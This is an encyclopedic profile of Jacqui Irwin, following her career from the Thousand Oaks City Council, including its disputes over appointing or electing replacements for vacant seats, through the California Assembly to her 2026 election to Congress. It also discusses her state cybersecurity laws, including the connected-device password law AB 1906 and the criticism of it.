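# Jacqui Irwin's career from Thousand Oaks city government to the California Assembly

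## Engineering work and ten years on the Thousand Oaks City Council

Jacqui Irwin (born 1962) is a Democratic politician from Thousand Oaks, a city of about 127,000 people in Ventura County, California. She has served in the State Assembly, the 80-member lower house of the California Legislature, since December 2014. In November 2026 she won the 26th district seat in the U.S. House of Representatives (Orozco 2026, *Salud Carbajal wins reelection in 24th Congressional District*), and she takes office on 3 January 2027.

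### Education and engineering

Irwin holds a bachelor's degree in systems engineering, the design of complex systems so that their parts work together. She studied at the University of California, San Diego, from 1980 to 1985, according to Vote Smart, a database of American politicians. She then worked for three years at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and for five years at Teledyne Systems, an electronics company. Her Assembly office's *Biography* and her campaign's *About Jacqui* both list these employers. The lengths of service come from a profile by the California Family Council, a Christian advocacy group that opposes much of her voting record.

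Neither of Irwin's own biographies gives any details of her engineering work. The laboratory had a long-standing role in the Navy's submarine-launched nuclear missile program, but neither biography connects Irwin with that program. *The Fleet Ballistic Missile Strategic Weapon System* (Gibson and Yanek, 2011) treats it as a case of systems engineering applied to a complex weapon.

The California Family Council, citing Irwin's campaign website, traces her involvement in city affairs to an effort by parents and school officials to improve dangerous high school sports facilities, which led the city and the school district to build new ones together. In 2003 she joined the city's Planning Commission, which reviews development proposals, and in 2004 she won a seat on the City Council.

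### How the council works

Thousand Oaks has five council members, who serve staggered four-year terms. They appoint the city manager and the city attorney, adopt a two-year budget and pass local laws. According to Conejo Valley Guide's *City of Thousand Oaks Special Election on June 2nd*, they also choose one member each year to preside over meetings as mayor. The Los Angeles Times' *Gillette Replaces Parks as Mayor* describes a unanimous council vote to make Dennis Gillette mayor. He was later one of Irwin's allies on the council. A mayor can easily end up in the minority on the council, as happened in Irwin's first year.

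*Mayors of Thousand Oaks, California*, from The Political Graveyard, lists Irwin as mayor twice, in 2007–08 and 2011–12. According to Vote Smart, her council committee work covered finance and audit, capital facilities, public safety and relations with other governments.

The Planning Commission was also a route to the council. Council members appointed the commissioners. Andy Fox had appointed Irwin, Gillette had appointed Tom Glancy, and Glancy would later appoint Joel Price. All three commissioners eventually joined the council, but only Irwin first won her seat in an election. Glancy and Price were first appointed to fill vacancies, and Irwin voted for both appointments.

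### The Masry vacancy, 2005

Ed Masry's illness led to the first vacancy. Masry was a lawyer famous for the $333 million settlement that he and the investigator Erin Brockovich won from the utility Pacific Gas & Electric over contaminated groundwater. He joined the council in 2000 and won a second term in 2004, but missed most meetings after March 2005. He resigned on 30 November 2005, with three years of the term left, and died five days later.

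State law gave the other four members thirty days to call a special election, appoint someone to serve until a special election, or appoint someone for the full three years. Mic Farris' *Democracy in Thousand Oaks* gives the most detailed account of what they did. Farris was a participant with a clear side. He later wrote the ballot initiative that took away the council's power to make long appointments, and he ran against Irwin in 2012. His footnoted essay cites council minutes, meeting videos and the local press, and the main events also appear in a grand jury report and in the *Los Angeles Times*.

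At a special meeting on 2 December, Mayor Claudia Bill-de la Peña moved to call an election. Fox, Gillette and Irwin voted the motion down and invited applications for the seat. "That decision is ours," Irwin said about choosing a successor, in remarks Farris quotes from the *Ventura County Star*. She argued that if the members made bad decisions, "we'll pay for them in the next election". She also considered a special election fiscally irresponsible and wanted the seat filled quickly.

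The accountability argument was weaker in Irwin's own case than it sounds. She had won a four-year term in 2004, so the next election at which voters could hold her accountable was in November 2008, when the appointee's three years would also end.

The cost argument depended on which election the council had in mind. In the days before the meeting, people had talked of about $100,000. City staff then estimated more than $250,000 for a stand-alone election and $178,000 for one combined with the county's June 2006 election. After the appointment, the county registrar of voters gave a much lower figure of $50,000, which the Ventura County Grand Jury's *Thousand Oaks City Council* (2006) compared with the council's $250,000. That comparison may overstate the error. Farris describes the $50,000 as the price of a combined election, which would make $178,000 the comparable staff estimate. The stand-alone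 estimate also looks less excessive in hindsight, since Conejo Valley Guide reported an expected cost of $200,000 when Thousand Oaks held a separate council election in 2015. Even so, the council had a cheaper option in June 2006 and turned it down based on a staff estimate more than three times the registrar's.

Two local newspapers attacked the decision in editorials. The *Ventura County Star* argued that choosing like-minded colleagues was not the council's job. It also pointed out that the city, which had tens of millions in reserves, had just given $250,000 to Hurricane Katrina relief. The *Thousand Oaks Acorn* called the decision "a slap in the face of democracy" and dismissed the argument about money as "poppycock".

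On 13 December the council interviewed 32 applicants and appointed Glancy, a dentist who chaired the Planning Commission, again by 3 to 1. More than a dozen speakers had argued against making any appointment, according to *Thousand Oaks Council Names Masry Successor* (Griggs, 2005) in the *Los Angeles Times*. Some objected to the date because Masry's memorial service was the same day. Masry had said he would prefer an election but would leave the matter to the council, a slightly less firm position than the protests suggested.

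The procedural dispute reflected a disagreement about growth. The council had often split 3 to 1 that year with the mayor on the losing side, and critics expected Glancy to add a fourth vote for development. They wanted a successor closer to Masry, who had favored slow growth. Irwin called such labels meaningless in a city that had set aside more than 45 percent of its land as open space, and said Masry had been "just like the rest of us". She praised Glancy, who had served with her on the commission, as hardworking and diligent.

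### The grand jury report

A county grand jury in California is a panel of citizens that can investigate local government as well as crime. Ventura County's 2005–06 grand jury looked into Thousand Oaks mainly because of the departure of city manager Philip Gatch, who had worked for the city for 38 years. In March 2005, Fox had asked Gatch to resign and implied there were enough votes to fire him. Firing him required three votes, and the council had not discussed the matter at any public meeting. Residents therefore suspected a violation of the Brown Act, the California law that bars a majority of a council from reaching agreement in private.

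The Ventura County Grand Jury found the evidence of a breach too unclear to justify proceedings against anyone, and the district attorney's office had found no evidence to support a criminal case. The jurors' conclusions about individual conduct concern Fox and do not mention Irwin. But they harshly criticized the council as a whole, writing that the city government "often gives the appearance that it fails to operate transparently and professionally" and describing a public perception that members settled many decisions before meetings began. One of their three examples was the refusal to hold an election for Masry's seat.

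These findings were about appearances. The closest thing to direct testimony came six years later, when Bill-de la Peña told a public council meeting that someone had phoned her three days before the 2005 interviews to say Glancy would get the seat. This is one opponent's recollection, though she gave it in front of the colleagues concerned.

The jurors recommended that the council revise its ethics code to address the impression of decisions made in advance. In April 2006 the council discussed an ordinance that would have required an election for every vacancy. Fox called the idea "reckless" because it responded to what he described as a one-time occurrence, and the council kept its discretion over whether to hold an election.

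### Measure B, 2008

Growth was on the ballot again during Irwin's first year as mayor. Home Depot wanted to build a second Thousand Oaks store on the site of a closed Kmart on Hampshire Road, a few miles from a branch of a smaller hardware chain, Do It Center. The traffic initiative that became Measure B would have obstructed the project. Opponents called the initiative a scheme by Do It Center to keep out a competitor, and the chain's chief executive, Jesse Ruf, had already fought off national rivals in two nearby cities.

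The measure covered the Home Depot site and any retail development of at least 75,000 square feet. Developers would have needed voter approval for any of these projects that looked likely to push traffic below a "C" on the letter scale traffic engineers use to grade roads. A "D" means that a road reaches 80 to 90 percent of its capacity at peak hours. About a dozen of the city's 174 intersections with traffic signals were already rated "D" or worse, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Traffic initiative could be costly*.

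Before deciding whether to adopt the initiative outright or send it to the voters, the council received a 97-page forecast from Economic & Planning Systems, a Sacramento consultancy. The consultants estimated that the city could lose at least $3 million a year in revenue, and that the county and the school, fire and parks districts could lose $6 million more. Harvey Englander, the spokesman for the initiative, called the study "a campaign brochure paid for by taxpayer dollars". Home Depot's consultant, Rob Stutzman, replied that discouraging development would obviously reduce the tax base. Stutzman's point is sound, but the measure did not forbid large stores, so the size of the loss depended on how many projects voters would reject and how many developers would stay away rather than face a vote.

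On 3 June 2008 voters rejected Measure B by 12,548 to 9,678, or roughly 56 percent to 44. The Pacific Coast Business Times' *Pro-business measures get clean sweep* gives this count and the opponents' label for the measure, "job-killer". City Manager Scott Mitnick told the *Los Angeles Times* that the city was concerned about the effect on its economy and services. Irwin was mayor at the time, but neither newspaper account includes a statement from her, so her own position is unclear and there is no good basis for counting the measure's defeat as her victory.

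### The Gillette vacancy and the right-to-vote ordinance, 2012

In February 2012, with Irwin again mayor, Gillette resigned because of ill health. As in 2005, nearly three years of the term remained, and three of the four members deciding how to fill the seat had dealt with the Masry vacancy. This time, however, the departing member asked his colleagues to appoint a replacement, which Masry had not done. The council could also now fill the seat at the general election already due that November, at an extra cost that staff estimated at less than $10,000.

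On 21 February the council nevertheless voted 3 to 1 to appoint someone for the rest of the term. Irwin, Fox and Glancy voted in favour and Bill-de la Peña dissented. The argument from cost no longer applied, and Fox said that an appointee needed three years in a stable environment after so much heated political rhetoric. Irwin agreed and said her main concern was "the stability of the city". Bill-de la Peña said afterwards that the real issue was power.

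Staff also advised that the council might not have time to pass the ordinance it needed to appoint someone until November and then hold an election. Fox later said that this option had been his first choice but the advice had ruled it out. Farris replies that under state law an ordinance relating to an election takes effect at once, and that the council had called meetings at 24 hours' notice before. The advice did not apply to the simplest alternative, which was to call the November election and leave the seat empty until then. The council voted unanimously to do this with its next vacancy, when Glancy resigned in May, shortly before his death.

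By then the council was under pressure. It had appointed Joel Price to Gillette's seat on 6 March, over Bill-de la Peña's objection, and both newspapers had condemned the decision to appoint. The *Acorn* headlined its editorial "Why do they fear a vote?" The day after the February vote, Farris had drafted an initiative to require an election for every council vacancy and let an appointee serve only until then. Supporters needed 7,279 signatures and turned in 10,421, of which the city found 8,332 valid.

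Under state law the council could adopt the text unchanged or put it on the ballot. On 10 July it voted unanimously to adopt it. Before the vote, Irwin asked Farris about the cost of elections, and he said even the most expensive one would cost $1.50 per resident. She voted yes with "reservations". She defended her earlier votes to appoint and warned that future councils would have less flexibility, but said that supporting what residents had brought forward mattered most. The *Acorn* welcomed the vote in an editorial, adding that it made political sense because it eased the controversy before an election.

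Nine candidates ran for two seats in that election, held in November. Irwin finished first with 22,369 votes, almost 8,000 ahead of Al Adam, who took the other seat, while Farris came fifth with 11,340, according to Ballot Book's *City of Thousand Oaks*. Her 24.2 percent share understates her support, because each voter could choose two candidates. Irwin had said in 2005 that voters would punish poor decisions, and they did not punish her. But the result is weak evidence that they approved of the appointments, because the council had already given up the disputed power and people choose a council member for many reasons.

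### Resignation and the 2015 special election

Irwin resigned from the council on 25 November 2014 to enter the State Assembly, with two years left in her term. Before 2012, her four colleagues could have appointed a successor for those two years, but the new ordinance required a special election, which the city held on 2 June 2015.

Rob McCoy, the evangelical pastor whom Irwin had just beaten in the Assembly race, won the election. On election night he trailed Ed Jones, a former council member and county supervisor, by 75 votes. The remaining ballots put McCoy ahead by 52, 6,468 to 6,416, and he thanked residents for insisting on an election instead of an appointment. He served as mayor from December 2018 to December 2019 and later resigned. Conejo Valley Guide's *Councilmember Rob McCoy Has Resigned from the Thousand Oaks City Council* noted that, under the city's ordinance, his seat too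 would probably stay empty until voters could fill it in November.

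## The 2014 election, committee posts and the move to Congress

Irwin moved from nonpartisan city politics to a partisan race in 2014, when the 44th Assembly District seat in Ventura County came open. Its Republican incumbent, Jeff Gorell of Camarillo, was running for Congress against Julia Brownley, the Democrat Irwin will succeed. Democrats made up 37 percent of the district's registered voters, Republicans 35 percent and voters with no party preference 22 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Irwin, McCoy to face off in swing Ventura County Assembly race*. Gorell had won in 2010 and 2012 with support from outside his party. IVN's *In AD-44, Candidates Irwin, McCoy Must Listen to Independent Voters to Win* (2014) describes him as the second most moderate member of the Assembly.

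### The three-way primary

In California's top-two primary, all candidates share one ballot and the two with the most votes advance to the November election, whatever their party. Irwin was the only Democrat on the June ballot, so she was very likely to advance. The closer contest was between two Republicans: Rob McCoy, pastor of a Newbury Park church, and Mario de la Piedra, a small-business owner from Camarillo.

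Irwin raised more than $315,000 by mid-May, McCoy nearly $220,000 and de la Piedra slightly more than $100,000. But the Los Angeles Times reported that business groups and Charles T. Munger Jr., a wealthy Republican donor, separately spent over $700,000 to help de la Piedra. He still finished last, with 13,116 votes to McCoy's 16,811 and Irwin's 24,225, although his outside supporters had spent more than $50 for each vote he received.

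All three candidates had appeared at a forum at California Lutheran University on 10 May, according to the Ventura County Star's *House, Assembly candidates weigh in on issues at CLU forum* (2014). One question was about fracking, or fracturing underground rock to release oil and gas. McCoy called it "a great opportunity" and complained that California stifled its citizens by denying them access to natural resources. De la Piedra opposed a ban because he put jobs first. Irwin said she was "very skeptical", which left open whether she would vote for a ban.

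They also disagreed about higher education. Irwin praised the University of California and said the state had to support its public systems. McCoy blamed "bloated administration" and centralization, and objected to spending Californians' money to educate people who were not citizens of the state. De la Piedra wanted to pay teachers based on performance. Irwin otherwise ran on her council record, her endorsements and her ability to work with both parties.

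### The general election and the two-thirds majority

The two Republicans together won 55 percent of the primary vote, so Irwin needed support from voters who had not chosen her in June. She told IVN that the district's main issues were "not partisan issues" and promised to approach every voter regardless of party.

Carson Bruno, a research fellow at the Hoover Institution, a Stanford University think tank, called the district a must-win for Republicans. He also thought McCoy "might prove too controversial for some", which would help a moderate Democrat. Another reason he expected Irwin to do better in November was that the Democratic share of the statewide Assembly vote had risen from 52 percent in the 2012 primary to 58 percent in that year's general election.

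Irwin won by 57,098 votes to 52,085, or 52.3 percent to 47.7. McCoy's reputation probably accounts for only a small part of that margin. Gorell, a much more moderate Republican, lost to Brownley on the same day with 48.7 percent in a congressional district that covered much of the same area. He did only one point better than McCoy, although he had the harder task of running against an incumbent.

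The seat also mattered for the Democrats' two-thirds majority in the Assembly. With at least 54 of the 80 seats there and two-thirds of the State Senate, Democrats could pass tax increases and put constitutional amendments on the ballot without Republican votes. They went into election night with 55 Assembly seats, according to CalWatchdog's *Early Returns*, so they could lose a net of only one and keep that majority. Winning Gorell's seat would offset a loss elsewhere.

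Irwin's was the only Assembly seat Democrats gained. Republicans defeated three Democratic incumbents and won an open Democratic seat east of San Francisco Bay, leaving Democrats with 52 seats, two short of a two-thirds majority. The shortfall mattered less immediately because the party had already lost its two-thirds majority in the Senate earlier that year after corruption scandals. Democrats regained two-thirds of the Assembly in 2016, when Irwin won her second term.

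### Re-election and a new district

Irwin won five more Assembly races, each against one Republican in the November election. *Jacqui Irwin*, a page in JoinCalifornia's archive of state elections, gives the same totals for her as the table.

| Year | District | Opponent | Irwin's votes | Opponent's votes | Irwin's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 44th | Kerry J. Nelson | 107,084 | 74,417 | 59.0% |
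| 2018 | 44th | Ronda Baldwin-Kennedy | 95,622 | 66,758 | 58.9% |
| 2020 | 44th | Denise Pedrow | 132,679 | 86,051 | 60.7% |
| 2022 | 42nd | Lori Mills | 118,131 | 96,482 | 55.0% |
| 2024 | 42nd | Ted Nordblum | 147,218 | 123,940 | 54.3% |

Irwin's lower vote shares from 2022 onward come from a different electorate, because new boundaries that year put her in the 42nd District, which stretches from Simi Valley and Thousand Oaks to Malibu, Pacific Palisades and Bel Air. In January 2025 the Palisades fire burned across the new district from the ocean to the mountains. Irwin and Assemblymember John Harabedian later introduced a resolution urging the president and Congress to send disaster aid, according to her Assembly office. She also took up the case of a Pacific Palisades condominium community that could not rebuild because of a gap in state law.

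### Committee posts

Most Assembly bills go first to a standing committee on their subject, whose members can amend or stop them. The chair sets the hearing schedule and directs the staff who analyze the bills. Irwin chaired two of these committees, neither of which dealt mainly with technology. The accounts of what she achieved there come from her Assembly office, which summarizes the results without naming the bills.

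Irwin chaired the Military and Veterans Affairs Committee from 2014 to 2021, a useful post for a member from Ventura County, which has a large naval base. Her office credits her with removing barriers to mental health care for service members, reforming the administration of the state's veterans' homes, and strengthening consumer protections for National Guard members and reservists called to active duty.

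From 2022 to 2025, Irwin chaired the Revenue and Taxation Committee. There she worked to make sales tax agreements more visible to the public. In these agreements, a city typically returns part of its sales tax revenue to a company that locates its sales there. She also tried to expand options for filing income tax returns directly with the government, and to tell more low-income workers about the Earned Income Tax Credit, which can pay them a refund larger than the tax they owe.

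Irwin now chairs the Joint Committee on Climate Change Policies. It reviews the state's climate programs and makes recommendations, so it has less direct control over bills than a standing committee. She had more direct influence when she wrote Assembly Bill (AB) 1207 of 2025, which extended California's cap-and-invest program through 2045. The program limits greenhouse gas emissions and sells companies permits to emit. According to Irwin's Assembly office, the law also directed the California Air Resources Board, which runs the program, to prioritize affordability. Irwin and Assemblymember Cottie Petrie-Norris later issued a joint statement on the board's proposal for carrying out the law.

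Her most important standing committee for technology has been Privacy and Consumer Protection. As a member, she can question witnesses and vote on data and technology bills before they reach the full Assembly, but she does not control the agenda. She chairs the Select Committee on Cybersecurity, which holds hearings but normally does not vote on bills. Her other current committees are Agriculture, Business and Professions, Rules, and Utilities and Energy.

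### Laws outside technology

On 7 November 2018 a gunman killed twelve people at the Borderline Bar and Grill in Thousand Oaks, including Ron Helus, a sheriff's sergeant. The next year Irwin wrote two of her best-known laws, both on gun violence restraining orders, which let a court temporarily bar a person from having firearms. One raised the maximum length of an order from one year to five. The other required law enforcement agencies to adopt policies on using the orders, which matters because longer orders make no difference if officers never ask for them. Irwin also secured $3 million for recovering guns from people who could no longer legally own them.

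Her 2017 bill, AB 705, changed how community colleges place new students. Colleges had relied heavily on placement tests, which sent many students into remedial English and mathematics courses that did not count toward transfer to a four-year university. The law required colleges to consider high school coursework and grades, and to give students the best chance of completing transfer-level English and mathematics within a year. Colleges also had to justify placing students in remedial courses, where previously a low test score could be enough.

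AB 660 of 2024 dealt with the many date phrases on food packaging, which can lead people to throw away safe food. Since 1 July 2026, manufacturers that print a date have had to use "BEST if Used by" for quality and "USE by" for safety. They can no longer print "sell by" dates for shoppers to read. Irwin also wrote a ban on powdered alcohol and, with Assemblymember Phil Ting, a requirement that plastic beverage containers contain at least 50 percent recycled plastic by 2030. Her 2025 laws included AB 992, which raised education standards for police officers.

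It is harder to say how much of her work concerns technology. Her campaign's *Record of Accomplishments* credits her with 86 laws but doesn't date the count. CalMatters' *Jacqui Irwin* counts 45 bills in the current legislative session, of which 29 passed, 7 failed and 9 were pending. Neither source sorts its total by subject, so the share that concerns technology can't be calculated from these figures. Any estimate would also depend on what counts as technology law. For example, Irwin wrote rules for charities that raise money through sites such as GoFundMe, which could count as either technology law or consumer protection.

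### The 2026 race for Congress

Brownley, who was 73, announced on 8 January 2026 that she would not seek an eighth term. Roll Call's *California Rep. Julia Brownley is latest Democrat to announce retirement* (2026) placed her in a wave of older Democrats leaving the House. Irwin entered the race within hours. She was in her sixth Assembly term, and term limits barred her from seeking another, according to Orozco's *Democratic Assemblywoman from Thousand Oaks announces congressional bid* (2026).

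The open seat was much safer for a Democrat than the Assembly district Irwin had won in 2014. Three forecasters rated it "solid" or "safe" Democratic, according to Ballotpedia's *California's 26th Congressional District election, 2026*. In November 2025, Californians had approved Proposition 50, a new congressional map that Democrats had designed to gain seats after Republicans redrew the map in Texas. The new map made little difference to the 26th's partisan balance, moving the district from eight points more Democratic than the country to nine on an index that compares districts' presidential votes with the national result.

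Irwin also had the party's support. Her campaign listed endorsements from Brownley, both of California's U.S. senators and the leaders of both houses of the state legislature. She took 41.3 percent of the vote in the June primary. An unofficial count on the California Secretary of State's *U.S. House of Representatives District 26* page, which had her at 41.0 percent, put the Republican Sam Gallucci second with 21.2 percent. Michael Koslow, the Republican who had lost to Brownley in 2024, and Chris Espinosa, the second-placed Democrat, each had just under 10 percent. Liam Andres O'Neill Hernandez, who had called for Medicare for All and universal child care in The Signal's *The 26th Congressional District* (2026), received 1.7 percent. The five Democrats together had nearly 59 percent, so Gallucci had little prospect of winning in November unless some of their voters switched to him.

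Political action committees funded by the cryptocurrency industry spent $366,028 to support Irwin in the primary, according to Citation Needed's *CA H 26*, a page that tracks political money from cryptocurrency and AI interests. The page lists no primary spending by AI-focused committees. Irwin's own campaign had raised $708,000, of which only $3,500 came from donors in the cryptocurrency and AI industries. The spending shows that the committees preferred her to her rivals, but it is not evidence that she promised them anything in return.

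Irwin said little about AI in her campaign material, even though she had written a state law on AI training data two years earlier. In her launch statement, she promised to fight "Trump's assault on our democracy and values" and to prioritize public safety, affordability and the needs of Ventura County, but she did not mention technology. The campaign's summary of her record lists "government and personal cybersecurity" among the subjects of her laws, but not AI. KEYT, a local television station, did mention in its report on her launch that she had worked on a National Conference of State Legislatures task force on AI, privacy and cybersecurity. These materials give voters little indication of how she would approach federal AI legislation.

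In November Irwin faced Gallucci, who, like McCoy, was a pastor. She led by 111,693 votes to 69,258, or 61.7 percent to 38.3, in the California Secretary of State's count from the evening after the election. Every precinct had reported, but counties keep counting mail ballots for weeks and the state does not certify the result until December, so the final totals will differ.

Her share was more than five points above Brownley's 56.1 percent in 2024. Little of that difference came from the new map, which barely changed the district's partisan balance. 2026 was a strong year for Democrats across California, and they also gained eight seats in the State Assembly, where the district boundaries had not changed. Deborah Klein Lopez, a Democrat, won the 42nd District seat that Irwin was leaving.

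## Cybersecurity laws for state agencies and connected devices

In her first year in the Assembly, Irwin became chair of its new Select Committee on Cybersecurity. Retailers, banks and government agencies had suffered serious attacks in the preceding years, and Governor Jerry Brown had ordered a state cybersecurity task force in 2013. According to the California State Auditor's *High Risk Update—Information Security* (2015), the committee was to look for weaknesses in information security, build partnerships for responding to threats, and report by the end of 2015.

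The committee held two hearings that year, which raised doubts about how well the state protected Social Security numbers, tax returns and health records. According to *State Auditor*, an August 2015 news report in Government Technology, Irwin drew on the hearings for her first cybersecurity law. A former systems engineer, she called cybersecurity "one of the most pressing threats to public safety and national security". In 2021, after a breach at a city water system, she told Techwire in *Cybersecurity Bills Would Emphasize National Standards for State* that a new hearing on infrastructure such as water utilities was a high priority.

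Irwin also co-chairs a task force of the National Conference of State Legislatures. It was called the Task Force on Cybersecurity in 2019, according to Techwire's *Irwin*. It covered privacy as well by May 2022, when Irwin (2022) presented to its members on connected devices. It is now the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Cybersecurity, according to the Office of Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin.

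### Security assessments for state agencies: AB 670

California's administrative manual already required state agencies to assess their computer security every two years, but nobody enforced the rule. Irwin said fewer than a third had ever been assessed, according to the staff analysis for the final vote, the California Assembly's *AB 670 (Irwin)* (2015). Her 2015 bill, AB 670, dealt with independent security assessments, in which someone outside an agency checks its systems for weaknesses. "The state bears a responsibility in actively defending the information it collects," she said in a statement to the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization, quoted in its *Information technology security* (2015).

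The State Auditor's report came out that August, while the bill was in the Senate. Of 77 agencies that fully answered a survey, 73 did not fully comply with the state's security standards. Of 41 agencies that had certified to the Department of Technology that they fully complied for 2014, 37 told the auditor they had not. The auditor thought the certification form's poor design might have contributed to the incorrect certifications. The department had started its own audits, but at its current pace it would have needed about 20 years to audit every agency.

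The auditor recommended assessing each agency at least every two years and letting the department require agencies to redirect money to repairs. Irwin's bill had included both provisions in June, but they were absent from the final version, which the Senate amended nine days after the audit came out.

| | Bill in June 2015 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every agency at least once every two years | At least 35 agencies a year |
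| Method | Federal security standards, with scans for known weaknesses and, where appropriate, simulated attacks | Basic standards that the state's information security office sets |
| Who receives the full results | Only the agency assessed | The security office and the Office of Emergency Services, as well as the agency |
| Money for repairs | The department could require an agency to redirect funds | No such power |

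In August, Irwin had mentioned resistance from state agencies. Cost may also have been a factor, since the department expected to spend about $1.9 million a year on 12 staff to carry out assessments. No lawmaker in either house voted against the final bill, and Brown signed it on 6 October, according to the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2015).

The law requires the security office to rank agencies by risk, using criteria it chooses. These may include the personal, health and financial data that agencies hold and any signs that they have hidden a failure to comply. The office can assess an agency itself or require an assessment by someone else, and the California Military Department can also do assessments. The agency pays for the assessment, which Irwin's office priced at $10,000 to $40,000. The check usually takes one or two days, and a written report follows two or three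 weeks later.

Information about an assessment is confidential while it is under way. The state's public records law applies to the finished results, but it already allowed agencies to withhold records that would reveal a weakness to attackers. The public can therefore learn about overall performance more easily than about a particular agency's defenses.

Irwin's office counted 384 state bodies under the security office. At 35 assessments a year, assessing each body once would take 11 years. The California State Auditor's *State High-Risk Update—Information Security* (2022) counted 108 agencies directly under the governor's authority, which makes the problem look smaller. The department's schedule gave each of these agencies an average of one assessment every two years, an interval that the final law did not include. The Military Department carried out most of the assessments, and at least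 35 agencies received one in both 2019 and 2020.

Agencies scored poorly in 135 assessments between January 2018 and March 2021, averaging 54 points out of 100 against a target of at least 90. The average was 52 in both the first year and the first months of 2021. Individual agencies may have improved even though the average didn't, because the mix of agencies can change from year to year. But of 11 bodies the department tracked on a separate measure combining assessments with compliance audits, three had improved slightly about a year after their first scores, two had the same score and six had got worse.

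The state's information security chief said agencies had become better at resisting phishing emails and outside attacks. The department also disputed many of the auditor's conclusions. In 2019 Irwin had told Techwire that agencies under the department were "definitely moving in the right direction", but the later scores offer little support for that view.

AB 670 got the state to test its systems regularly, but testing alone does not fix them. By August 2020 the Legislature had not given the department power to redirect agencies' money, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2015-611 Recommendation Responses* (2020).

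### Later bills on state systems

The department's rules did not apply to bodies outside the governor's direct authority, such as the offices of the attorney general and the secretary of state. In 2019 the State Auditor examined 33 of these bodies and found high-risk deficiencies at 21. One had not changed the default passwords on its equipment, according to AP's *Auditor Uncovers CA State Government IT Security Flaws*. Irwin called the findings "proof that these offices require external oversight".

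Irwin had tried to legislate on state agencies' cybersecurity before 2022. Her AB 3193 failed in 2018, the Assembly Appropriations Committee held AB 1242 in 2019, and AB 809 cleared its first committee without discussion in April 2021. She returned to the subject with AB 2135, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2022, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2135* (2022). The bill would require the state agencies it covered to adopt security standards that met federal criteria and to undergo an independent assessment every two years, according to *AB 2392 (Irwin)* (2022), an April staff analysis of another Irwin bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

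Irwin has had less success in changing how agencies design their networks. AB 749 of 2023 would have required "Zero Trust" security, in which a network checks users and devices at every interaction, even if they are already inside it. The California Assembly Committee on Accountability and Administrative Review's *AB 749 (Irwin)* (2023) lists what agencies would have needed by 1 January 2026: multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), tools to detect attacks on individual computers, and thorough activity logs. The bill failed on 1 September 2023, when a Senate committee held it without sending it to the floor, according to CalMatters' *AB 749* (2023).

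Irwin tried again in 2025 with an almost identical bill, AB 869. It passed the Assembly 78–0, but a Senate committee held it on 29 August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB869* (2025). The state's income tax agency, the California Franchise Tax Board (2025), warned that the requirements could disrupt a major computer project already under way, and suggested an exemption or a delay. The unanimous floor vote suggests that few members objected to the idea, but each agency would have had to rebuild systems it was using every day.

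### Connected devices: AB 1906 and SB 327

Irwin's best-known cybersecurity law, AB 1906, applies to private manufacturers. When Brown signed it in September 2018, Irwin cited a 2016 attack in which malicious software called Mirai took over routers, cameras and video recorders and used them to flood other computers with traffic. Sites including Twitter and Netflix went down for six hours. "We must stop our own devices from being leveraged against us," she said in her office's *Assemblymember Irwin Bill to prevent hacking of IoT devices signed into law* (2018). IoT stands for Internet of Things, a common name for connected devices.

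State Senator Hannah-Beth Jackson introduced a companion bill, SB 327, in February 2017, almost a year before Irwin introduced AB 1906. Jackson's main concern was privacy. She acted after learning that shops in the United States still sold My Friend Cayla, a connected doll that Germany had banned, according to Government Technology's *California Governor Approves Bills Tightening Security, Privacy of IoT Devices*. By the final votes, the two bills had the same requirements, and neither could take effect without the other. A member of Jackson's staff said this kept the two houses on an equal footing. AB 1906 met much more opposition than AB 670, passing the Assembly 60–17 and the Senate 29–8.

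Since 1 January 2020, manufacturers have had to give each connected device sold in California "a reasonable security feature or features". The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1906* (2018) requires these features to suit the device's nature and function and the information it may collect, hold or send, and to protect both device and information from unauthorized access, use or changes. The law covers anything that can connect to the internet, directly or indirectly, and has an Internet Protocol or Bluetooth address.

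A more specific rule covers devices that people can log in to from outside their local network. The login counts as a reasonable security feature if each device has its own preset password, or if users must create a new password or other login method before first using the device. This rule is "subject to" the three general tests, a phrase that later caused trouble.

A home camera that its owner can watch from a phone at work might come with the same factory password as every other unit and never require the owner to change it. Anyone who found the password in an online manual could try it on thousands of cameras. The camera would meet neither condition of the password rule, so its maker would have to defend it under the general tests, which would be hard because the camera films inside people's homes.

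A camera maker could satisfy the password rule by giving each camera a different password, or by keeping a shared one and making buyers replace it during setup. The law therefore still allows shared passwords, although the security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *New IoT Security Regulations*, described it as a ban on default passwords.

Device owners cannot sue under California's connected-device law. Only the attorney general, city attorneys, county counsels and district attorneys can enforce it, and it sets no fine. A company that only buys finished devices and puts its own brand on them does not count as the manufacturer.

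The law exempts devices whose functions already fall under federal security requirements, as well as health care activities that medical privacy laws regulate. Manufacturers are not responsible for unrelated software that users install and do not have to stop owners from modifying their devices. App stores do not have to check whether products comply.

### Criticism of the device law

Manufacturers complained that they could not tell what "reasonable" meant. The Telecommunications Industry Association asked Brown to veto both bills. It argued in *AB 1906 (Irwin) and SB 327 (Jackson)* (2018) that lawyers would end up defining technical standards through lawsuits, and that the right level of security depends on how a customer uses a device. Schneier instead worried that companies wanting to avoid the law could call it too vague to enforce.

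Irwin's office replied that devices vary widely and that detailed technical rules are "doomed to be quickly outdated". Jackson said the bills left companies to use their best judgment. Their argument explains why the Legislature avoided a fixed checklist, but it is little help to a manufacturer deciding whether a particular camera complies.

The California Manufacturers and Technology Association had a different objection, that imported devices would escape the rules. Jackson answered that foreign products would have to meet the same standard. The text supports Jackson on this point, because its definition of a manufacturer depends on where the devices are sold, not where they are made.

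Robert Graham, a security researcher, made a more technical case against the law in Errata Security's *California's bad IoT law* (2018). He argued that manufacturers improve security by removing dangerous features, and that adding features can give attackers new ways in. He also said the password rule was based on a misunderstanding of Mirai. Most of the vulnerable devices already required owners to choose a new password for the web page that controlled them, but Mirai got in through Telnet, an old tool for controlling computers remotely, which had a separate login.

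The home camera could have the same flaw. Its maker might improve the password in the phone app but leave open another login whose password never changes. Whether this would be legal depends on the meaning of "subject to". The camera complies if a good app password is enough, but the second login could break the law if the general tests still apply to the whole device.

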